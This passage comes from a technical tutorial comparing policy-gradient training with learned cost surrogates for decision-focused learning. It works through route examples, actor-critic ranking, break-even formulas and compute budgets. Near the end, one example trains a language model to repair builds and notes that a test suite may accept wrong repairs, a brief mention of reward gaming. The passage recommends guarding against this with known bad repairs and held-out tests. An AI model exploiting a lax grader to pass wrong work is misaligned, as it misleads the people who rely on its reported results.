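Here a is the sampled option and S is the surrogate. Computing the sum requires no solver calls because it uses only S. Statisticians call S a control variate, and a baseline is the special case where S is the same for every option. Zhao, Zhang and Wang show that the estimate is correct on average no matter how inaccurate S is.

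Suppose a policy picks route A (30 minutes) or route B (20 minutes) with equal probability. The true gradient of the expected time with respect to s, the number that controls the choice, is 2.5. The surrogate predicts the right time for B, and its predicted time for A varies across the table.

| Surrogate's time for A | Gradient if the van takes A | Gradient if it takes B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
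| No surrogate | 15 | −10 | 2.5 |
| 16 (from before the roadworks) | 6 | −1 | 2.5 |
| 30 (correct) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The outdated surrogate still reduces the noise and leaves the average unchanged. Backpropagating through it directly would give −1, which has the wrong sign. With only two options, a well-chosen baseline would remove the noise just as well. A control variate is more useful when the model makes many choices at once, because it can credit each choice separately.

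Even a perfect surrogate does not always minimise the variance of the gradient estimate. Zhao, Zhang and Wang give an example with two yes-or-no choices that depend on the same parameter, where the cost is 1 if both answers are yes and 0 otherwise. At even odds, the variance is 12/64 without a control variate and 3/64 with the exact expected costs as the control variate. A small adjustment to those costs brings it to zero. The exact costs minimise the variance of each choice's own term, but the gradient for a shared parameter sums these terms, and their errors can reinforce or cancel one another. Zhao, Zhang and Wang's method computes an adjustment for neural networks without extra cost evaluations, and it reduced the remaining variance on all three tasks tested. They also cite a 2018 study by Tucker and colleagues in which control variates of this kind gained little over ordinary baselines.

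### Rank candidates with a learned critic

In reinforcement learning, a policy trained alongside a model of its costs is called an actor, and the cost model is called a critic. The critic learns from measured costs and can supply the baseline or replace the measured cost in the policy gradient. It is most useful in multi-step problems because it can immediately estimate a decision's full cost, which may appear only hours later.

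Hoppe, Baty and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Decision-Making*, use the critic to compare candidate decisions. The actor is a neural network followed by a solver. The network gives each part of a decision a score, and the solver finds the allowed decision with the highest total score. One training update works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the scores several times, and run the solver on each version to get candidate decisions.
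2. Estimate the long-term value of each candidate with the critic.
3. Average the candidates into a target, with more weight on those the critic rates highly.
4. Move the scores so that the solver's average decision under noise gets closer to the target.
5. Update the critic from recorded decisions and their results.

Step 4 uses a Fenchel–Young loss, a convex loss whose gradient is the actor's average decision under noise minus the target. Suppose three of four candidates take route A and one takes route B, and the critic estimates 30 minutes for A and 20 for B. The target weights each candidate in proportion to e^(−cost/τ), so a lower temperature τ favours the better candidates more strongly. With τ = 10, route B makes up 48% of the target but only 25% of the candidates, so the update raises B's score. With τ = 1, the target is almost entirely B.

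The critic only has to rank the candidates well, because training never uses its slope. It can still rank them wrongly: if its estimate for A stayed at 16 minutes after the roadworks, B's share of the target would fall to 18% and the update would favour A.

Hoppe and colleagues compared their method with PPO, which treats the scores as random actions and the solver as part of the environment. Both methods used the same solver and type of critic. On three multi-step problems, their method outperformed PPO by 16% (vehicle scheduling), 77% (choosing which products to offer) and 92% (finding paths on a grid to a moving target). It was also more consistent. On the grid problem, the standard deviation of the final result across ten starting points was 0.6, compared with 47.0 for PPO.

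The method needs up to 61 solver calls per update, while PPO needs two. Training took 31 to 34 minutes instead of 3 to 10. Hoppe and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training episodes, which favours the method that makes more solver calls per episode. The extra calls only produce candidates, which the critic scores without more trips. The method therefore suits problems where the solver is fast and real outcomes are slow or expensive to observe.

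When a decision has no later consequences, the critic may be unnecessary. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning* (2026) explains that evaluating the candidates directly is enough in such cases. With recorded travel times, for example, the team can score each candidate route on its recorded time. On three problems of this kind, Hoppe and colleagues' method, with access only to the costs, matched a version that learned by imitating expert solutions.

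The experiments do not cover a lasting change in conditions. In *Structured Reinforcement Learning*, Hoppe lists this as an open problem and notes that most current methods assume the same conditions in training and use.

### Refresh the surrogate when the real cost stops improving

The remaining question is when to collect new measurements. A fixed schedule may collect them too early or too late, so some methods use the validation cost as a trigger. Pfrommer, Huang and Sojoudi (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Flow-Matching Policies*, do this for robot controllers. A flow-matching policy turns random noise into a short sequence of movements by following a learned velocity field, and it usually learns by imitating demonstrations. Their procedure aims to improve on the demonstrator:

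1. Train the policy to imitate the demonstrations, and fit a surrogate that predicts the reward of a movement sequence.
2. Generate a group of sequences for each situation, vary them slightly, and rate them with the surrogate.
3. Train the policy to reproduce these sequences, with much more weight on the highly rated ones.
4. After each pass, run the policy in the simulator and measure its real reward on a validation set.
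5. When the real reward stops improving, record new runs of the current policy, add them to the data, and continue training both models.

The weight in step 3 is e^(2a), where a is the rating, standardised within the group. If one sequence in a group of four rates 1 and the others 0, it gets about 100 times the weight of each of the others. Small errors in the surrogate's ranking can therefore have large effects. Pfrommer and colleagues expect the policy to drift eventually towards sequences that the surrogate overrates. The real reward then stops improving, which triggers new runs of those sequences. Refitting then corrects the surrogate where it was wrong.

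In tests on a simulated unicycle with six reward functions, the method generally had 50% to 85% lower cost than imitation. On all six, it also beat a version without a surrogate, which weighted recorded runs by their measured rewards. The surrogate let the method try many new movements between rounds of data collection. The evidence comes only from this simple simulated vehicle.

This trigger, unlike the Gaussian process's standard deviation, would respond to roadworks, because the validation runs measure current costs. But step 5 keeps all the old records, which slows the correction after a closure, as in the earlier example. A team can decide whether to drop the old records by comparing them with new runs on similar decisions.

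The validation runs after every pass also add to the total, but Pfrommer and colleagues do not seem to count them when they plot performance against the number of training runs. These runs may add little expense in a simulator. A company that validates on real trips would have to budget for them, and could make fewer extra trips by checking less often or by using trips it makes anyway.

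## Choose between the policy gradient and a learned surrogate

Teams don't need to make this choice if a structure-specific loss such as SPO+ fits their problem. Such a loss requires an objective that is linear in the predictions, constraints that don't depend on the predictions, and a record of the true values.

A fourth condition is that the solver must minimise the cost the team actually incurs. Signorelli and Lombardi keep the solver's cost function separate from the true one, because planners often treat uncertain travel times as fixed or leave out minor constraints. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) sets out a training loop for losses like SPO+ that only compares solutions of the solver's own problem and never computes the regret. If the solver's objective leaves out a fine for late delivery, SPO+ therefore leaves it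 out too.

### When all four conditions hold

Silvestri and colleagues compared their policy gradient with two structure-specific losses on a knapsack problem with 50 items of unknown value. They generated the values from five input features, using a fifth-degree polynomial with added noise, and trained linear models, which cannot represent that relation. They generated five datasets and split each in three different ways, with 80% of the examples for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They stopped training when the validation score stopped improving.

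| Training method | Relative regret | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.022 | 41 |
| Policy gradient | 0.009 | 150 |
| Policy gradient with an extra term for linear objectives | 0.008 | 83 |
| SPO+ | 0.003 | 40 |
| Fenchel–Young loss with perturbed optimizers | 0.002 | 45 |

The policy gradient removed more than half of the regret left by accuracy training, but the structure-specific losses removed about nine-tenths of it with less than a third of the passes. On two smaller problems, where the value of a selection depends on pairs of items, SPO+ and the policy gradient with the extra term differed by less than the variation between runs. So SPO+ or a similar loss is the better starting point when the four conditions hold.

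### When predictions enter the constraints

If the item weights are unknown, the chosen items may not fit in the bag. Silvestri and colleagues let the solver repair the selection afterwards. With a penalty of 20, discarding an item loses 20 times its value, and adding one late earns only a twentieth of its value. They ran a similar test with an unknown bag capacity. In a third problem, set cover, the solver buys sets of items to meet an unknown demand for each item and pays extra for any shortfall.

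The main specialised competitor was CombOptNet, a 2021 method for using an integer program with predicted constraints as a neural network layer. The table gives relative regret after repairs.

| Problem | Penalty | Accuracy only | CombOptNet | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, unknown weights | 5 | 0.168 | 0.189 | 0.126 |
| Knapsack, unknown weights | 20 | 0.615 | 0.822 | 0.212 |
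| Knapsack, unknown capacity | 5 | 0.556 | – | 0.367 |
| Knapsack, unknown capacity | 20 | 2.520 | – | 0.800 |
| Set cover | 1 | 2.35 | 3.04 | 1.93 |
| Set cover | 10 | 22.40 | 374.17 | 7.08 |

The policy gradient had the lowest regret in every row, and its lead grew with the penalty. One reason is that the other two methods did not train on the penalty. On the problem with unknown weights, each method's prediction error and number of passes were the same at every penalty, so the same models were probably scored three times. CombOptNet needs a differentiable loss on the decision, and its developers used the squared distance from the best decision, which does not include the repair cost.

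In the problem with unknown weights, about 98% of the policy gradient's selections needed a repair, compared with 93% after accuracy training. But its regret rose much more slowly as the penalty increased, which suggests that the model learned to leave room in the bag and add items late. That wastes at most the value of the items, while the penalty for discarding them has no such limit.

These results use one recorded outcome per input. When Silvestri and colleagues tested the same models on 30 outcomes per input, the regret at a penalty of 20 was 1.106 for the policy gradient and 2.418 for accuracy training. Accuracy training's regret was therefore 2.2 times the policy gradient's, down from 2.9 times with one outcome.

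On a fractional knapsack problem, where the solver may pack part of an item, a method that Hu and colleagues designed for this type of problem did slightly better than the policy gradient. At a penalty of 2, its regret was 0.492, against 0.512 for the policy gradient and 0.600 for accuracy training, but its results varied about five times as much between runs.

### Scenario sampling and a nonlinear cost

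Scenario sampling, compared earlier, has the solver plan for many possible outcomes at once. This takes more computation per decision because each scenario needs its own repair decisions. With 50 items and 100 scenarios, the solver has 10,050 yes-or-no variables to set instead of 50, and Silvestri and colleagues had to stop it after 30 seconds on the knapsack problems. The policy gradient moves most of the computation into training, which suits a team that makes many decisions a day with one trained model.

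The production-planning problem has a nonlinear cost. A factory chooses whole-number quantities of ten products, up to 400 units in total, and its cost grows with the square of each surplus or shortfall, at different rates. The policy gradient nearly halved the regret but took 246 passes instead of 142.

Silvestri and colleagues present this as a problem that no other decision-focused method can handle, but they compared their method only with accuracy training. Without the whole-number rule, the cost is strictly convex and the only constraints are simple limits, so implicit differentiation seems applicable. Rounding should matter little when typical quantities are in the tens. A team with a similar problem should try implicit differentiation before running 246 passes.

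These experiments used only synthetic data and linear models. Silvestri and colleagues expect real data to have a weaker signal and more noise, which could increase the variance of the policy gradient. A flexible model that fits the data well would probably gain less than a linear one.

None of the experiments included a learned surrogate. Signorelli and Lombardi compared the two approaches directly, but the ranking changed from problem to problem. A team therefore has to estimate which will work better for its own costs and budget.

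### Compare the errors of the two gradients

Onoda and colleagues write the expected squared error of an estimate as

squared error = bias² + variance

The policy gradient has no bias, and averaging N fresh cost evaluations divides its variance V by N. A fitted surrogate has little variance, but its bias B stays the same however often the training code queries it. The policy gradient is therefore more accurate when

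N > V / B²

In the two-route example, the true gradient is −1.21, and V is 6.0 with the mean-cost baseline. Suppose a surrogate is correct except that it predicts 25 minutes for route A instead of 30. Its gradient is −0.60, so its squared bias is 0.37. The policy gradient has a smaller squared error than the surrogate once it has about 17 fresh evaluations.

If the surrogate's time for A is wrong by e minutes, the break-even number is about 410/e².

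| Surrogate's time for A | Surrogate's gradient | Fresh evaluations at which the policy gradient is more accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes | −1.09 | 411 |
| 28 minutes | −0.97 | 103 |
| 25 minutes | −0.60 | 17 |
| 21 minutes | −0.12 | 6 |
| 16 minutes (before the roadworks) | +0.48 | 3 |

Predicting more quantities greatly raises the break-even number. Adding the 50 unused roads from the earlier example raises V to about 173. A surrogate that has learned to ignore those roads keeps the same bias, so the break-even number for the 25-minute surrogate rises from 17 to about 470.

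The rule is stricter than necessary for that surrogate. Its gradient has the right sign and half the right size, so doubling the learning rate would correct it, and training would still end with the van on route B. With the 16-minute surrogate, training ends with the van on route A at any learning rate. With many outputs, a surrogate can also be too steep for some and too flat for others, which changes the direction of the whole step in a way that no single learning rate can correct. When Suh and colleagues compared simulator gradients with score-function gradients, they also found that bias affected which local minimum training reached more than it affected the speed of training.

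N can also count evaluations from more than one training step. If the learning rate is small, the model barely changes over ten steps, so the noise in those steps partly cancels, while a bias pushes in the same direction at each step. A batch of 32 examples with one draw each exceeds the 17 evaluations in the simple case, and 15 such batches exceed 470.

To use the rule, a team has to estimate B without knowing the true gradient. It can subtract the surrogate's gradient from the averaged policy gradient, square the length of the difference, and subtract V/N to remove the part due to noise. With 100 evaluations in the example, the standard error of the policy gradient is 0.25, so a bias of 0.60 is about 2.5 standard errors and can be distinguished from noise. With 17 evaluations, it can't. The policy gradient may therefore be the better choice well before the team has enough evaluations to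 show that it is.

Suh and colleagues used a similar difference to limit the weight of a simulator's gradient when averaging it with a score-function estimate. Onoda and colleagues found that noise in the score-function estimate made this limit inefficient with small samples, and that it had to be tuned for each task. The estimate of B has the same weakness, so it is best for catching large errors.

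### Price the evaluations

The rule gives the number of evaluations the policy gradient needs for one good step, but the budget must cover the whole training run. Signorelli and Lombardi generated 1,000 examples per dataset and trained on 800. Silvestri and colleagues needed 150 passes over their training data. With 800 examples, 150 passes and one draw per example, training takes 120,000 solver calls. Run one after another, these calls take 20 minutes at 0.01 seconds each, or about 14 days at 10 seconds each.

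The table compares this with methods from earlier sections. The numbers of calls come from different experiments, so they indicate only the rough scale.

| Method | Calls per example | Calls for 800 examples | At 0.01 s each | At 10 s each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 150 | 120,000 | 20 minutes | 14 days |
| Surrogate with a Gaussian process per example | 42 | 33,600 | 6 minutes | 4 days |
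| SPO+ | 41 | 32,800 | 5 minutes | 4 days |
| LANCER, ten rounds | 10 | 8,000 | 1 minute | 22 hours |

Checking 100 validation examples after each of the 150 passes adds 15,000 calls to these totals, and trying five learning rates multiplies the total by five.

The policy gradient can run only one batch of solver calls in parallel, because each step has to wait for the one before it. With batches of 32, each pass through the data has 25 steps and the full run has 3,750. If each call takes 10 seconds, the run takes at least 10.4 hours, even with 32 solvers running at once. LODL's calls don't have to wait for one another, so more of them can run in parallel.

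A surrogate also takes time to fit. If fitting takes ten minutes and saves 90,000 calls to the downstream cost, the surrogate saves time overall only if each call takes more than about 7 milliseconds.

Evaluating costs on real operations can take too long. A company that makes 20 trips a day would need more than 16 years to make 120,000, so it has to start from a model trained on existing records and use real trips only for small corrections and checks.

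Even methods designed for live feedback need many decisions to learn from. In the pricing task of Benslimane and colleagues, the linear model had 2,000 parameters, and after 2,000 rounds every method was still within 11% of choosing at random. The researchers extended the task to 10,000 rounds so that differences between the methods could appear.

A team with few evaluations can also choose where to make them. In Liu's two-route example, x runs up to 8 and the better route changes near x = 1, so data from x between 0 and 2 is much more useful than data from the rest of the range. Data beyond x = 4 mostly improves the fit where the decision is already clear. Choosing where to evaluate matters more for a surrogate, because its builder picks the points in advance, while policy-gradient training takes measurements wherever the current model is.

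### Compare the speed of change with the speed of measurement

When conditions change, the policy gradient can adapt only as fast as it receives new costs. In the roadworks example, a solver with current road times could compute enough of them in seconds, while collecting enough from real trips took about eight days.

It also matters whether the change is sudden or gradual. After a sudden change, such as route A going from 16 to 30 minutes overnight, a surrogate fitted to the old records is so wrong that three fresh evaluations work better than it. Suppose instead that route A takes 30 minutes today and has been slowing by one minute a day. The company times ten trips on it each day, and the trip times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. It refits its estimate to the last two days.

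The average record is then one day old, which makes the estimate one minute too low. The noise in 20 trips adds a variance of 25/20 = 1.25, so the expected squared error is 1 + 1.25 = 2.25, a root-mean-square error of 1.5 minutes. By the earlier formula, the policy gradient needs 410/2.25 ≈ 182 fresh evaluations to match that accuracy in a single step. If each evaluation is a real trip and the company makes 20 a day, this takes about nine days, during which the road slows by another nine minutes.

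A longer window would reduce the noise but increase the lag. With ten days of records, the noise variance falls to 0.25, but the estimate is five minutes too low. The policy gradient then needs only about 16 evaluations to match it. A refitted surrogate can therefore keep up with a gradual change if the team discards old records quickly enough.

In a changing environment, the policy gradient is better when a solver, simulator or checker can supply many up-to-date costs before the next change. It tends not to be better when each cost comes from a real decision, because a model of the cost learns more from each measurement.

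### Six conditions and the method each favours

| Condition | Favours the policy gradient | Favours a learned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one evaluation | Milliseconds, or seconds with many machines | Seconds to hours, with few machines |
| Speed of change | Sudden changes, with a solver or checker that is already up to date | Stable costs, or gradual drift with frequent refitting |
| Output dimension | A few dozen numbers, or text with a fast checker | Hundreds of numbers, many of which rarely affect the decision |
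| Known structure | None: discrete outputs, or costs with many jumps | Costs that are a sum of parts a model can learn, such as minutes per road |
| Feedback | Only a total cost, and few records so far | Separate costs for each part, or a long log of past decisions |
| Risk of live trials | Harmless trials in a simulator or test suite | Trials that could hurt customers or damage equipment |

If all four conditions at the start of this section hold, a structure-specific loss overrides the table.

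The evidence for the feedback row comes mainly from Benslimane and colleagues. Observing a separate cost for each chosen item or road reduced the regret of their mixture by 26% on pricing, 39% on energy scheduling, and more than half on shortest path and item selection. If the individual costs are missing only because they aren't recorded, the easiest improvement may be to start recording them.

When the rows favor different methods, live risk and price come first, because they determine which methods the team can run at all. If the policy gradient would take 16 years of trips, its lack of bias doesn't matter. Among the remaining methods, comparing V/N with B² is a better guide than looking at dimension or speed of change alone, since both affect the choice through V, N or B.

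### A model that repairs software

Suppose a company trains a language model to repair failing software builds. A test suite scores each repair in two seconds, and the engineers change the tests every day. The output is text, the score is a discontinuous black-box function of that text, and a bad repair does no harm during training.

The policy gradient is the natural choice for training a model to repair failing builds, with the other attempts at the same build supplying the baseline. With 2,000 builds, 16 attempts at each and 20 passes, training takes 640,000 test runs, which would take 15 days one after another but less than two hours on 200 machines. A surrogate would have to predict test results from the text of a repair, and past results might be wrong for the current tests.

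The test suite may accept wrong repairs, so the team should run known bad repairs through it before training and hold out some tests to check the final model.

If human reviewers scored the repairs instead, at 100 a day, the same run would take more than 17 years. The company would then have to apply the policy gradient to a reward model's scores and keep sending a sample of new repairs to the reviewers.

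### A model that forecasts demand for shops

Suppose a supermarket chain forecasts demand for 200 products, and a solver uses the forecasts to plan the next morning's deliveries. The true cost includes spoiled food, lost sales and warehouse overtime. A simulator can estimate this cost in one minute per plan. Testing poor plans in real shops would leave shelves empty.

The solver's objective leaves out overtime, so SPO+ would train on the wrong cost. Demand records cover 800 past days, so the chain can train for accuracy first without running the simulator.

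Running the policy gradient from there for 150 passes takes 120,000 simulator runs, or 5.2 days on 16 machines, and with 200 predictions it could well need more passes. A surrogate fitted to 40 runs per past day needs 32,000 runs, which take 1.4 days. The simulated costs are stable for months at a time, so the surrogate's records stay valid and the chain can reuse them for a new forecasting model. These conditions favour the surrogate.

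The chain can also prepare for price changes by having the simulator log spoilage, lost sales and overtime hours separately. The surrogate can then predict those three quantities, and a known formula can multiply them by current prices. If overtime pay rises, the chain needs no new simulator runs, provided the solver makes the same plans as before. A new warehouse would change the overtime hours, so the chain would have to discard the overtime records and run the simulator again.

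Before using the trained model, the chain should compare the old and new forecasts on the simulator itself. Testing both on 100 past days that the surrogate has never seen takes 200 runs, or about 13 minutes on 16 machines. If the real cost has improved less than the surrogate predicts, the chain can continue training with the policy gradient on the simulator. Five passes would take another 4,000 runs, or about four hours. This short period of training can correct some of the surrogate's bias without having to learn the whole problem from noisy estimates.
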